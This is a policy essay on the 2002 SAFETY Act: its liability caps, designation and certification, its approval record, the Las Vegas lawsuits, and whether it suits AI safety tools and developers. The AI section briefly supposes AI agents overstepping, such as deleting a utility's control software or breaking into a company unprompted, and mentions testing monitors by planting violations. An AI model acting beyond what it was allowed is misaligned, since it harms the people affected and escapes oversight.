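# The 2002 SAFETY Act as a model for liability protection of AI safety tools

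## 2001 to 2006: why Congress limited liability and how the law works

The SAFETY Act (Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act) is a United States federal law that limits the liability of sellers of antiterrorism products and services after a terrorist attack. It became law on November 25, 2002, as part of the Homeland Security Act, which also created the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). A seller applies to DHS, which examines the product. If DHS approves it, the seller is protected from some or nearly all of the claims that victims could bring if the product failed during an attack. The Act protects sellers of defenses and leaves anyone who commits or aids the attack fully open to suit. Some writers on AI policy now propose a similar bargain for artificial intelligence, with legal protection in return for passing an outside check. Such a law could protect companies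 that sell tools for testing or restricting AI systems, or it could protect the companies that build the systems.

### Liability and insurance after September 11

Tort law, which in the United States is mostly state law, lets an injured person sue whoever caused the injury for money, called damages. The Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security Act of 2002* (2008) explains that states may hold the seller of a defective product strictly liable, meaning liable even if nobody was careless. A product can be defective because the factory made it wrongly, because a safer design was feasible, or because the seller left out a warning that might have prevented the injury. Companies manage this risk by buying liability insurance, which insurers can sell if they can roughly estimate how often claims will come and how large they will be.

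Before September 11, 2001, insurance contracts normally covered terrorist losses, according to *Terrorism Insurance* (2001), testimony given that October by GAO, Congress's audit agency. After the attacks, insurers did not know what to charge for this cover. The following February, GAO's *Terrorism Insurance* (2002) reported that companies were leaving the market because they thought they could not estimate how often future losses would occur or how large they would be.

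This combination was awkward for a company selling gas masks or bomb detectors, because its product might fail when thousands of people depended on it, and victims would have little hope of collecting from the terrorists. Richard Armey, then majority leader of the House of Representatives, used this argument for the Act in a speech printed in the Congressional Record's *Extensions of Remarks* (2002). Armey argued that useful technologies already existed, but companies were keeping them from state and local governments and private buyers for fear of "potentially unlimited and uninsurable liability". Certain federal agencies could promise to cover a contractor's losses under an older statute, Public Law 85-804, but a city or a stadium could not. Armey also worried that lawsuits over one attack might bankrupt a company whose technology could have prevented the next.

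It is hard to tell how many products companies actually withheld. Armey named none in his speech. Sebok (2003), a law professor who thought the basic idea sound, noted in his column *The SAFETY Act of 2002* that many manufacturers had not bothered to apply and seemed to be finding the insurance they needed anyway. In the preamble to its *Regulations Implementing the Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002* (2006), the Department of Homeland Security concluded only "tentatively" that fear of liability was holding the market back too much. It also conceded that, with protection on offer, companies might bring out more products that were, on average, less effective. There is good contemporary evidence of the insurance shock, but the claim that it kept important technology away from buyers rests mostly on assertion.

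### Designation and the cap

The basic approval is called designation. It is open to any product, service or software that someone designed, developed, modified or procured for the specific purpose of preventing, detecting or deterring terrorism, or of limiting the harm. Once DHS approves it, the thing becomes a "qualified anti-terrorism technology". The statute, in the United States Code's *Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies* (2023), gives DHS seven criteria to consider:

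1. whether the US government has used the technology before, or whether it has shown substantial utility and effectiveness;
2. whether it is available for immediate deployment;
3. whether the seller faces an extraordinarily large or unquantifiable liability to third parties;
4. whether there is a substantial likelihood that nobody will deploy it without the Act's protection;
5. how much risk the public runs if nobody deploys it;
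6. what all the scientific studies that are feasible show about its capacity to reduce harm;
7. whether it would be effective in defending against terrorism.

The economic argument for the law depends entirely on the third and fourth criteria, but an applicant does not have to meet either of them, or any other particular criterion. The Department of Homeland Security interprets the criteria as factors to weigh. It considers itself free to add others, to approve a technology that fails some, and to reject one for failing a single criterion. Armey wanted this flexibility and hoped for a list of approved products "as broad and inclusive as possible". As a result, a product can get protection even if its maker would have sold it without that protection.

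A seller whose technology is designated must carry liability insurance, and the amount DHS requires caps what the seller can owe for all claims from one attack combined. DHS sets that amount by considering the technology, the seller's existing cover, what comparable sellers carry and the history of mass-casualty losses. It may not require more than private insurers will reasonably sell on the world market, or so much that the premiums would unreasonably distort the product's price. The cap therefore depends on what cover the market offers at a tolerable price, and the harm a failure might do is only one of several considerations. Under the 2006 rule, the cap holds even if the seller lets the policy lapse, although DHS may then end the designation. After a lapse, victims would have to collect the capped sum from the company itself.

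### What happens to the lawsuit

Designation also means that claims must go to a federal court, which applies the tort law of the state where the attack took place, except where the Act overrides it. The Act does not explicitly bar ordinary state-law suits, but the Congressional Research Service infers that it bars them, because otherwise victims in states without similar limits would sue under state law and the Act would have no effect there.

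The court may not award punitive damages, which serve to punish a defendant and go beyond the victim's loss. Nor may it add interest for the time before judgment. Noneconomic damages, the money for pain, grief and similar harms that come with no bill, go only to people who also suffered physical harm, and each defendant pays only its own share of them. That second limit matters a good deal. In many states the rule is joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the full amount from any one of several wrongdoers. Sebok's illustration is an attack for which the terrorists are 90 percent responsible and the failed product 10 percent. The seller then owes 10 percent, and the victim must try to get the rest from the terrorists. (Sebok applies this to damages generally. By the Congressional Research Service's reading, joint and several liability survives for economic losses such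 as medical bills and lost wages, unless state law has abolished it.)

Finally, the court reduces the award by whatever the victim has received, or is entitled to receive, from other sources such as health insurance. Ordinary tort law often lets victims keep both payments, on the theory that a wrongdoer should not benefit from the victim's insurance.

The text is less clear about who can be sued. The statute provides that the federal claim covers only injuries "proximately caused by sellers". From this the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) concludes that victims can sue only the seller over how the technology performed. They could not sue an arena that bought a scanner, for example, or the companies that supplied the scanner's parts. DHS reasons that if victims could sue the arena, the arena would then sue the seller, which would undermine the seller's protection. But the same statute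 requires the seller's insurance to cover customers and suppliers "to the extent of their potential liability", and requires all of them to waive claims against one another for their own losses. Those clauses seem inconsistent with the view that customers and suppliers have no liability. DHS responded by announcing that, in appropriate cases, the insurance need protect only the seller, and by requiring only a good-faith effort to obtain the waivers. Its reading may well be right, and it makes the Act attractive to buyers as well as sellers, but it is an agency's interpretation of a short and clumsy sentence.

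### Certification and the government contractor defense

A seller can apply for certification, a higher level of approval, together with designation or after it. DHS then conducts what the statute calls a comprehensive review of the design. It must determine whether the technology will perform as intended, conforms to the seller's specifications and is safe for its intended use. The seller supplies safety and hazard analyses. DHS may also rely on outside experts and on tests from an independent laboratory, even if the seller hired the laboratory.

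Certification adds a presumption that the company can use the government contractor defense, which the Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* in 1988. The defense usually protects a company from liability for design flaws in something it built to the government's specifications. According to the Department of Homeland Security's current glossary, the contractor must also have warned the government of hazards that the contractor knew about and the government did not. The SAFETY Act keeps the name but drops most of these conditions. The government need not have specified or bought the product, so a certified company gets the presumption even if it sells only to private customers such as shopping malls.

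Victims can rebut the presumption only by showing that the seller acted fraudulently or with willful misconduct in submitting information to DHS. The statute requires only "evidence" of this, but the 2006 rule requires clear and convincing evidence (a tougher standard than the usual civil one) of a knowing and deliberate intent to deceive the agency. Proof of bad design or careless testing does not help the victims if the seller reported honestly to DHS.

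Officials and legislators have disagreed about which claims the defense blocks. In an exchange printed in the Congressional Record's *Homeland Security Act of 2002* (2002), Trent Lott, the Republican leader, confirmed to Senator Lincoln Chafee that it would block only design-defect claims. DHS also applies it to claims that the seller failed to warn. The Congressional Research Service observed that the wording seems broad enough to cover even manufacturing defects, although a court could read it more narrowly. A narrower reading could make certification useless to a seller whose design is sound but whose factory is unreliable.

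### The event that switches the protection on

None of this applies unless the Secretary of Homeland Security decides that an "act of terrorism" has occurred. The act must be unlawful and must harm a person, property or an entity in the United States (or, in some cases, an American airliner or ship elsewhere). It must also involve using, or attempting to use, a weapon or other means designed or meant to cause mass destruction, injury or other loss to US citizens or institutions.

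The Act defines an "act of terrorism" broadly, requiring neither a political motive nor a foreign link. DHS counts financial harm, and it counts attacks launched from abroad if their effects reach the United States, with cyberterrorism specifically in mind. The procedure is more restrictive, because only the Secretary can determine that an act of terrorism has occurred. The 2006 rule lets the Under Secretary for Science and Technology exercise every other power in the Act. The statute sets no deadline for the Secretary's decision. If an approved scanner injures someone through an electrical fault unrelated to an attack, or if the Secretary never makes the determination after an attack, ordinary tort law governs and the approval provides no protection in court.

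### How the 2006 rule runs the program

DHS began working under an interim rule in October 2003 and granted only six approvals in the first sixteen months. The final rule took effect on July 10, 2006. As of June 2026, it was still in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated edition of federal regulations.

DHS tells applicants within 30 days whether their application is complete. It then has 90 days to decide and can take another 45 without giving a reason, so a complete application should take no more than about five and a half months. It can take longer, because DHS may end the 90 days by asking for more information. DHS now says on its program page that a growing number of applications contain too little information to evaluate. Rejected applicants cannot appeal. DHS keeps confidential both the contents of an application and the fact that a company has applied.

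Approval lasts five to eight years under the rule, and in current practice typically five. After it expires, protection continues indefinitely for units sold while it was in force, so the liability cap could still apply in 2027 to a scanner sold in 2007.

Two variants cover products that do not fit the normal process. A prototype that has done well in the laboratory but needs a field trial can get a developmental testing and evaluation designation. This presumptively lasts no more than 36 months and covers only attacks within that period, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) can end it at any time. The department's *Developmental Testing & Evaluation (DT&E) Designations* includes the security program of the T-Mobile Arena in Las Vegas, approved in October 2023 with an expiry date of November 30, 2026. For mature products built to an established standard, DHS can issue a block designation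 or block certification, which approves the technology once for every qualified seller. Each seller then files a short application, without having to prove the technical merits again, and gets an answer within 60 days.

Under the interim rule, protection would end automatically if a seller significantly modified an approved product without DHS's consent. Commenters, including the American Bar Association's public contract law section, objected that after an attack, a victim's lawyer could search through years of small changes and argue that one of them had voided the protection long before. DHS dropped the provision, though sellers must still report any change that takes a product outside the description in its approval. They need not report routine changes or alterations that a buyer makes without their agreement. If DHS does not respond to a report within 60 days, the modified product is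 covered. If DHS objects, it can order the seller to bring the product back within the approved description and can announce that the approval does not cover the modified version, but it cannot use a modification to cancel protection retroactively.

### An invented example: the scanner that missed a bomb

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company makes bomb scanners and DHS has set its required insurance at $50 million. An attacker carries a bomb past one of the scanners into an arena. The Secretary determines that this was an act of terrorism, and victims sue the company for $400 million, arguing that the scanner's design was defective. They claim $200 million for medical bills, lost wages and damaged property, $140 million for the pain and suffering of people with physical injuries, and $60 million in punitive damages. The victims' own insurance covers $80 million of the bills. A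 jury accepts every claim and finds the company 25 percent responsible. The state normally applies joint and several liability.

Without approval, the company owes the full $400 million. If it carries the same $50 million policy, it must pay the other $350 million itself. If it cannot, it goes bankrupt and the victims divide what is left. They can also try to sue the arena.

Designation removes the punitive damages, which leaves $340 million. The company owes only a quarter of the pain and suffering damages, or $35 million instead of $140 million, so the total falls to $235 million. Subtracting the $80 million covered by other insurance leaves $155 million. The cap then limits liability to $50 million, which the company's insurer pays. The cap alone would have produced the same figure here, because the earlier steps change the payment only when they bring the total below the cap.

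Certification gives the company a defense to the whole design claim, so it owes nothing unless the victims prove that it deceived DHS.

| Status of the scanner | Company and its insurer owe | Claims they do not owe | Victims' own losses with no payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | $400 million | $0 | $0, if the company can pay |
| Designation | $50 million | $350 million | $210 million |
| Certification | $0 | $400 million | $260 million |

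The last column excludes punitive damages, which don't compensate anyone for a loss, and the $80 million from the victims' own insurance. The injured and their families bear the remaining loss unless they can collect from the attacker or the government chooses to help. On DHS's reading, they cannot sue the arena over the scanner's failure.

Proof of fraud would remove the contractor defense but would not restore the full claim, because the company would keep the protections of designation and still owe no more than $50 million. Sebok found it "extremely odd" that a company that lied to get its approval would keep the limits on damages. Sebok's larger complaint was that victims lose much of their right to sue and get nothing in exchange. The September 11 Victim Compensation Fund had also restricted lawsuits, but it paid the people who gave them up, whereas the SAFETY Act has no fund.

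## 2004 to 2026: how often the program is used and what tested it

DHS keeps a public list of technologies it has approved under the SAFETY Act, but it does not seem to publish a total. In its *Supporting Statement for SAFETY Act*, filed around 2024 to justify the program's forms to the White House budget office, DHS wrote that it did not intend to publish statistics. Usage figures therefore have to come from news reports and from counting the entries on the list.

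### Counting the approvals

The program started slowly. Washington Technology's *More products, services win Safety Act protections* (2005) reported that more than 70 initial applications had produced only 23 approvals by August 2005. "Candidly, we have not done enough to take advantage of this powerful tool," said Michael Chertoff, then Secretary of Homeland Security. The pace soon picked up, and FCW's *DHS approved 65 technologies under Safety Act* (2009) gave the department's figures for the first five years.

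| Year | Certifications | Designations only, including test-stage ones | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2005 | 34 | 11 | 45 |
| 2006 | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| 2007 | 22 | 45 | 67 |
| 2008 | 24 | 41 | 65 |
| Total | 125 | 115 | 240 |

For later years there are only occasional running totals. The Heritage Foundation's *Expand the SAFETY Act to Make the U.S. More Secure* (2017) put the number of approvals at nearly 900 as of March 2017. HSToday reported that the thousandth approval came about fifteen years after the first, so around 2019. In late August 2026, DHS's *Approved Technologies* listed about 1,281 entries, counting ten to a page. By these figures, DHS granted roughly 80 approvals a year from 2009 to early 2017 and roughly 40 a year after the thousandth.

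The slowdown may be smaller than it looks. *United States SAFETY Act Program Fundamentals*, a white paper from the drone-detection company Dedrone, says sellers can keep an approval off the public list. The earlier milestones may include these unlisted approvals. Even so, it is hard to see how *Terrorism Liability Protections Available Under the SAFETY Act* (Ramish, Bolinger and Dickinson, 2026) arrives at "thousands" of approved products and services.

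The number of distinct technologies is lower than 1,281, because a renewal gets a new entry. DHS approved Satellite Air-Land Motor Service's cargo screening in August 2021, and the same service appears again among DHS's approvals for July 2026. One guard company has two nearly identical entries from a single day in 2021. Many entries also expired long ago. If DHS grants about 40 approvals a year and most last five years, only about 200 are in force at any time.

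Certifications made up just over half of the first 240 approvals but about a third of the full list by January 2026, when the Department of Homeland Security's *Certifications* had about 431 entries. The department's separate list of test-stage approvals, which it gives to promising prototypes, had about 121 entries in April 2026.

In the budget-office filing, DHS also estimated that it would receive 130 applications a year for designation, 60 for renewal, 20 for test-stage approval and 10 for certification, and that each designation or renewal application would take 80 hours of work. That is a total of 220 applications a year, compared with about 40 new entries on the list. Perhaps DHS rejects most applicants, or many give up when it asks for more information, or many approved applicants stay off the list. The estimates may also be poor. DHS said that they reflected actual submissions, but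 the same tables include 500 hours of work a year for a form that it expected nobody to file. Without published figures for rejections or average processing times, there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

### From scanners to stadiums

Most of the early approvals went to equipment. Of the 73 that Government Executive (2006) categorized, 14 were sensors for biological and chemical agents, 14 were perimeter surveillance and intrusion detectors, 12 were airport screening products and services, and only six were software or other IT equipment.

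Since then, the program has spread to the places that buy such equipment. DHS approved the National Football League's *Best Practices for Stadium Security* in December 2008. In July 2012, Yankee Stadium became the first sports facility to receive its own designation, according to Security Magazine (2012). In 2016, DHS certified Lambeau Field, home of the Green Bay Packers, and the certification covered the whole property, including the locker rooms and parking areas. Dedrone's white paper lists approvals for the Cleveland Browns' stadium company in 2023 and for the league again in 2024. In the first months of 2026, DHS approved security programs at a ballpark in San Diego, a football stadium in Las Vegas and an arena in Milwaukee.

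Stadiums apply for approval as "sellers" of their own security, even though buyers of an approved product are already supposed to be safe from suit. Ramish and colleagues explain that they do so because their suppliers' approvals can leave gaps. Approvals for a camera and a guard service do not cover the venue's decisions about how to use them together, but approval of the whole program does.

DHS has also approved products and services less like the gas masks and bomb detectors of 2002, including fencing, bomb-sniffing dogs, active-shooter drills and FedEx's delivery of emergency medical stockpiles. In 2021 it approved the American Water Works Association's process for writing standards, but not the standards themselves.

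### AI products with approval

Several products on the list use AI to spot weapons or drones. DHS approved a bag-screening machine from Qylur Intelligent Systems in August 2022. The machine uses AI trained for each venue to detect weapons and explosives, and the approval includes continuing updates to its algorithms.

ZeroEyes, whose software looks for drawn guns in security-camera video, received a test-stage designation in May 2022 and full designation later. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had given an award to another firm's video-analysis software in 2006, although the company's announcement (ZeroEyes, 2022) called its test-stage designation the first award of any kind for video analytics. The company said DHS had tested the product for more than a year, according to Urgent Communications' *ZeroEyes earns key DHS designation, reducing legal liability for customers*. When the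 software flags a gun, a military or police veteran at a ZeroEyes center checks the image before anyone alerts the police, so DHS was judging the human review as well as the software. The company aims to send the alert within three to five seconds. A competitor, Omnilert, announced full designation for its own gun detector in 2025, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Omnilert's AI Gun Detection Receives SAFETY Act Designation* (2025).

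These approvals are narrower than the marketing can make them sound. ZeroEyes has a designation, which caps its liability but does not give it the contractor defense. The cap applies only after an act of terrorism. The company's co-founder, Sam Alaimo, said that customers would have protection in "a school shooting that is a terrorist incident". Ordinary tort law applies if the software misses the gun in any other shooting, or if a false alarm sends armed police into a school.

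Dedrone's designation, from April 2024, covers its tracking software, DedroneTracker.AI, and its radio-frequency sensors. The company calls itself the first counter-drone firm to win designation, which is right only if test-stage approvals don't count, since the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) gave one to AeroDefense in 2019. DHS's policy on counter-drone systems, which the white paper reproduces, limits the protection they can get. A system for general sale must not break federal criminal law on intercepting signals or interfering with aircraft. Systems that would otherwise break those laws can get protection only where one of four federal departments (Defense, Energy, Justice or Homeland Security) uses them, and only for uses that department has approved. So a stadium can buy protected drone detection, but the policy restricts protection for systems that jam or seize drones.

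None of these approvals is for a general-purpose AI model. In each case DHS examined a product with one defensive job.

### Cybersecurity: eligible, but rarely approved

The Act can cover cyberattacks, but DHS did not certify any cyber products until April 2015, more than ten years into the program. It then certified a FireEye system that runs suspicious files inside a simulated computer to see what they do, along with a companion product. *DHS breaks new ground with issuance of SAFETY Act certifications*, a commentary by the law firm Pillsbury, welcomed the decision and noted that customers had already been using both products for years.

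DHS later approved a few other cybersecurity products and services. It certified Cisco's network malware protection in March 2016 and Honeywell's cybersecurity consulting that July. Honeywell's designation covered only federal contracts, and its certification covered only contracts made through the Defense Department. In 2019 DHS gave a test-stage designation to Claroty, which monitors industrial control networks. The Heritage Foundation called cybersecurity companies "woefully underrepresented" among the nearly 900 approvals of 2017. Ramish and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that more cybersecurity companies were applying. But of twenty approvals that DHS listed between February and early September 2026, none was for a product that defends computer networks.

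In the Heritage paper, Brian Finch (a partner at Pillsbury) and David Inserra blamed the low uptake partly on companies having only recently recognized cyber threats, and partly on a mistaken belief that the Act did not apply. They also mentioned a worry that seems better founded, that the Secretary would have to call a cyberattack an "act of terrorism" before the protection applied. Most of the lawsuits that security vendors fear probably come from data theft by ordinary criminals. A Secretary seems unlikely to make that declaration over stolen credit card numbers, even if the definition could cover such a theft.

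Finch and Inserra proposed that Congress let the Secretary declare a "cyber incident" instead. The other conditions, such as unlawfulness, actual harm and intent to cause harm, would stay the same, so they regarded this as a change of label and not an expansion of the law. But the new label might well have mattered in practice, because a Secretary could have used it without the political and diplomatic consequences of announcing a terrorist attack. A House bill introduced in December 2013, H.R. 3696, had already proposed a similar trigger, a "qualifying cyber incident". Congress did not enact it, and an act of terrorism remains the only trigger.

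### The Las Vegas lawsuits

On October 1, 2017, a gunman in the Mandalay Bay hotel in Las Vegas fired on the crowd at an outdoor music festival and killed 60 people. MGM Resorts International owned both the hotel and the concert venue. Contemporary Services Corporation (CSC), a contractor, provided security at the festival, and DHS had certified some of its services less than six months earlier, according to Claims Journal (2018).

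On July 13, 2018, MGM sued victims of the Las Vegas shooting, asking federal judges to declare that it owed them nothing. It sought no money from them. MPR News' *MGM files lawsuits denying liability over Las Vegas shooting* (2018) reported more than 800 defendants in California and more than 200 in Nevada, all of whom had threatened to sue the company or had brought suits that had since been dismissed.

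MGM argued that victims could not sue it because CSC's services were certified and the Act lets victims sue only the seller of an approved technology. MGM was a "downstream user" of those services, as The Nevada Independent reported. It also argued that claims against it might cause CSC a loss and would "inevitably implicate security at the concert", in the words of the complaint quoted in East Idaho News' *MGM Resorts denies liability for Las Vegas shooting*. The shooting counted as terrorism, it said, because the Act does not require an ideological motive. The Secretary had not declared the shooting an act of terrorism, but MGM's lawyers argued that the Secretary could make "no other determination" on the facts and that the Act did not give the Secretary the exclusive power to decide.

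The last step was the weakest, because the statute leaves that determination to the Secretary. Venable (2018), a law firm, noted that no mass shooting had received such a determination. One of its lawyers thought MGM should have waited for one and then moved to dismiss the victims' own suits. DHS responded that its Secretary had the authority to decide and "has not made any such determination" (Claims Journal, August 2018).

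The downstream-user argument also had a problem. CSC guarded the festival, but the gunman fired from a hotel room, and a claim that the hotel failed to notice him bringing in his guns is not obviously about CSC's work. Finch, who wanted wider use of the Act, said in the ABA Journal's *MGM Resorts uses an obscure law* that MGM was "drawing far too broad of a circle". He also called the case the first test of the Act in 15 years.

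In October 2019 MGM agreed to settle with the victims for between $735 million and $800 million, depending on how many took part, with its insurers paying most of it. The case ended without a ruling on the Act. No court appears ever to have applied the liability cap or the contractor defense, and no Secretary appears to have made the determination that would trigger them. Judges have not yet decided whether buyers are immune or which claims the contractor defense blocks.

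### Gaps at renewal

DHS's *FAQs* say that block approvals and test-stage designations can be extended past their end date, but ordinary designations and certifications cannot. A company with an ordinary approval whose renewal is still under review on that date loses protection for new sales until DHS decides. Sellers can reduce this risk by applying early, since DHS accepts renewal applications up to 24 months before expiry, according to Nixon Peabody, another law firm.

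The public list shows one possible gap in coverage. DHS certified a line of baggage scanners from Reveal Imaging Technologies until June 30, 2021, and the same models reappear with an approval date of March 3, 2022. Another approval may have covered the eight months between, and scanners sold before the expiry would have kept their protection in any case. A gap like this is probably worse for a stadium or a guard company, because it provides new services every day.

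In July 2025 Senator Gary Peters introduced S. 2551, which would let the Secretary temporarily extend a company's protection while DHS reviews its renewal application. According to Congress.wiki (2025), the company would have to file a complete application at least 165 days before expiry, the normal maximum length of a DHS review. The Secretary would have this power until the end of fiscal year 2029. The bill went to the Senate homeland security committee the same day it was introduced, and four months later Congress.wiki still listed no further action. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in January 2027.

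### Did the Act produce more or better security?

Supporters usually cite the number and variety of approvals as evidence of the program's success. HSToday called the thousandth approval "a testament to the success of the program", and Heritage made a similar argument. But the number of approvals measures how many companies wanted protection and qualified for it, not how many products would have stayed off the market without it. DHS does not require applicants to show that their products would have. FireEye's customers, for example, had used its products for years before DHS certified them.

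Companies also have reasons to apply besides fear of lawsuits. Federal purchasing rules direct agencies to consider SAFETY Act issues early, and Ramish and colleagues describe approval as a way to stand out from competitors. Alaimo made a similar point about ZeroEyes, saying its designation reassures customers who have never heard of the company.

The evidence that applying can change what an organization does is better, though still anecdotal. When the St. Louis Cardinals baseball team won a designation, its security director described upgrades that included background checks on all employees and vendors and barricades against vehicle attacks. He said the application also required the team to track metrics proving that the measures worked, Security Magazine reported. The Act could plausibly improve security in this way even if no one had withheld a product. But the team might have made some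 of those changes anyway, because stadiums had many other reasons to worry about attacks.

Settling the question would require comparing similar products or venues with and without approval, ideally including applicants that DHS rejected. Outsiders cannot do this because DHS keeps applications confidential. DHS has the files but does not appear to have published such a study.

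## The dispute over copying the Act for AI

The AI proposals that most resemble the SAFETY Act would have government license private bodies, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to check AI systems or their developers. Systems or developers that pass would get some protection in court. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, Gregory Allen cites the Act as a precedent for IVOs. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the IVO idea, sponsored the research. Published critics mostly attack the general idea of trading legal protection for verification and pay little attention to the 2002 law.

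### Protecting the defender or the source of the risk

The SAFETY Act protects companies that sell defenses against attacks by others, while most of the AI proposals would protect companies whose own systems might do the damage. This difference may be the most important objection to copying the Act for AI, though it is an inference from the statute and no published source makes it.

A scanner company that fears ruinous lawsuits may sell fewer scanners, which leaves the public less safe. But an AI developer that fears lawsuits may release a dangerous model later or with tighter controls, and encouraging such caution is a large part of tort law's purpose. Victims of a terrorist attack can also, at least in theory, sue the terrorist, while for harm caused by an AI system there may be nobody to sue besides the developer. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has warned that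 an AI agent might do something criminal by human standards without anybody being legally responsible for it, according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The best reply is that one company can both create a risk and sell a defense against it. For example, a developer whose model could help hackers may also sell it to businesses looking for flaws in their own software. But a law could protect the model for one defensive use without changing the developer's other liability, much as DHS approves AI gun detectors without approving AI in general.

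The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has proposed a model bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, that would make frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, strictly liable for catastrophes. Even this bill exempts suppliers of evaluation tools from strict liability if they are independent of the developer and did not materially shape the model, though they stay liable under other laws. The SAFETY Act is a reasonable precedent for protecting independent toolmakers like these, but a poor one for protecting developers.

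### The terrorism trigger

The Act's protections apply only after the Secretary of Homeland Security declares an act of terrorism. An AI agent's accidental deletion of a utility's control software would not qualify. A break-in at a company by an agent that wasn't told to do it probably wouldn't either, because the definition requires a weapon or other means that someone designed or meant to cause harm. This argument also follows from the statute, but no one has published it.

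Congress could write a different trigger. The Future of Life Institute's bill applies to harm that kills at least 100 people, seriously injures 500, destroys more than $1 billion of property within a year or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure, whether or not anyone intended it. Allen, writing about a federal insurance program for AI disasters, wants the law to specify in advance the kind of model failure, the size of the loss and the official who certifies it. His example is the drug company Merck, which fought its insurers over whether an "act of war" exclusion covered the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. The dispute, over about $1.4 billion, lasted until January 2024.

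So better drafting could solve the problem, but it could also make it harder for victims to recover damages. The SAFETY Act has done victims little harm because no Secretary appears ever to have used its terrorism trigger. Ohio's House Bill 628, which was still in committee in early August 2026, has no such trigger. It would give verified AI a presumption against tort liability for any harm in the category that the IVO had checked. Victims could defeat the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct, lying to the IVO, or hiding risks discovered later. Courts might apply such a law every week, and the SAFETY Act's record offers almost no guidance on what would happen.

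### Missing tests and fast-changing models

To certify a product, DHS must find that it will perform as intended and is safe for its intended use. Testers can check this for a baggage scanner by running bags through it, but a frontier model is harder to test because it is intended for almost any use.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, said in a June 2026 critique of a federal AI framework that OpenAI had proposed that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, a model's ability to improve itself, or even its capabilities in cyberattacks and biological weapons. It said there is also not yet a body of certified assessors to do the evaluations. The critique does not discuss the SAFETY Act, but any law that makes legal protection depend on passing a test would face the same problems.

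The Act's five-year approvals also last too long for AI. If a seller reports a change to its product and DHS doesn't answer in time, the approval covers the changed product by default. That makes sense for a scanner with a new conveyor belt, but it would be reckless for a model whose next version might have abilities nobody had examined.

The timetable is fairly easy to fix. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) suggests yearly insurance policies, with a fresh review whenever a developer starts a new frontier training run, releases a model's weights or finds capabilities beyond those in the last evaluation. A House discussion draft from June 2026 would require the largest developers to undergo verification every six months. Testing is also cheaper than for some earlier technologies. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) points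 out that testers can attack a live AI system at little cost, which they could not do with a nuclear plant.

But frequent reviews don't help much if reviewers disagree about what to measure. For now, this is a strong objection to certifying frontier models as safe. It is weaker for narrow tools, because a tester can plant known violations and count how many a monitoring tool catches. That score may not hold for the next, more capable model, so an approval would have to list the models that the tool can monitor.

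### Shopping for a lenient verifier

Under most IVO proposals, developers would choose and pay their own verifiers. Weil compares this to the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies issuing securities shopped for a credit-rating agency that would approve them. A verifier that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. The government could revoke the licenses of lenient verifiers, but it would need enough expertise to second-guess their technical judgments. Weil argues that a government with such expertise would need private verifiers much less.

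Allen replies that nobody supervised the rating agencies, whereas IVOs would operate under a public license. A Connecticut pilot program for IVOs and the Ohio bill both bar IVO staff from owning shares in or working for the companies they verify. The Ohio bill would also withdraw the legal presumption from any developer that obtained it through misrepresentation. An insurer that relied on an IVO's report would still risk its own money.

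These rules deal with fraud better than with leniency. An honest verifier that owns no shares in its client can still know that a strict report will send the client to a competitor. Allen's point about insurers is better, but it assumes that the developer still has liability to insure, and a strong legal shield would remove most of that liability.

The SAFETY Act largely avoids this problem. A seller may hire the laboratory that tests its product, but DHS makes the decision, and a rejected seller cannot apply to another department instead. On this point, the Act is a better precedent for a public gatekeeper than for IVOs.

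Weil would instead require developers to carry liability insurance and let the insurers do the checking, because an insurer that misjudges a risk has to pay. Underwriters Laboratories, the product-testing company that supporters of IVOs cite, began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who had this incentive. Weil concedes that the incentive weakens for the worst catastrophes, because an insurer that would go bankrupt anyway has no more to lose than a paid auditor.

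### Safe harbors and deterrence

A safe harbor protects a company from some claims if it meets stated conditions, so whoever writes the conditions has to know which precautions work. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, comments sent to a state panel on frontier AI, Weil and Arnold (2025) call it risky to set such conditions while the dangers and remedies are so uncertain. Ordinary liability rises with the harm, lets the company choose its precautions and postpones the hard questions until the facts are known. Under a safe harbor, a company has much less reason to do anything beyond what earns the protection. Weil and Arnold add that careful developers can already point to good practices as evidence of reasonable care.

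Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), however, describes immunity as a "carrot" that could encourage companies to be open about what they do. Weil also accepts that a judgment larger than a company's entire value adds no further deterrence, so a cap above that level would sacrifice little of it.

A cap on the SAFETY Act's model would probably be much lower, because DHS bases it on the insurance a seller can reasonably buy. Allen reports that OpenAI has at most roughly $300 million in coverage, while Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own balance sheet. A cap near the insurable amount would remove liability that frontier developers can clearly afford, which is where the threat of a lawsuit does the most good. Legislators can also get more openness by requiring it, as California did in 2025. Weil and Arnold seem right about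 strong safe harbors, but their argument is weaker against Connecticut's pilot, which would give an IVO's verification some weight as evidence in court without fully shielding the company.

Toolmakers also need some deterrence. An arena that buys a bad scanner endangers its own customers and staff, so it has good reason to choose carefully. But an AI developer buying a monitoring tool may be protecting mostly strangers, so it may care less whether the tool works.

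### Paying the victims

Anthony Sebok complained in 2003 that the SAFETY Act took away victims' claims and gave them nothing in return. Defenders of a cap can point out that an unlimited claim against a bankrupt company is not worth much, but two other federal laws address the same problem by providing more money.

Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers nuclear accidents, each reactor operator carries its own insurance. If that runs out, all operators pay an assessment for each of their licensed reactors. The federal government backstops both layers. Weil favors sharing costs among AI developers in this way, partly because each would then have a stake in its rivals' safety. Allen cites an industry report that sketches an AI version with about $500 million of private insurance and a shared pool in the low tens of billions.

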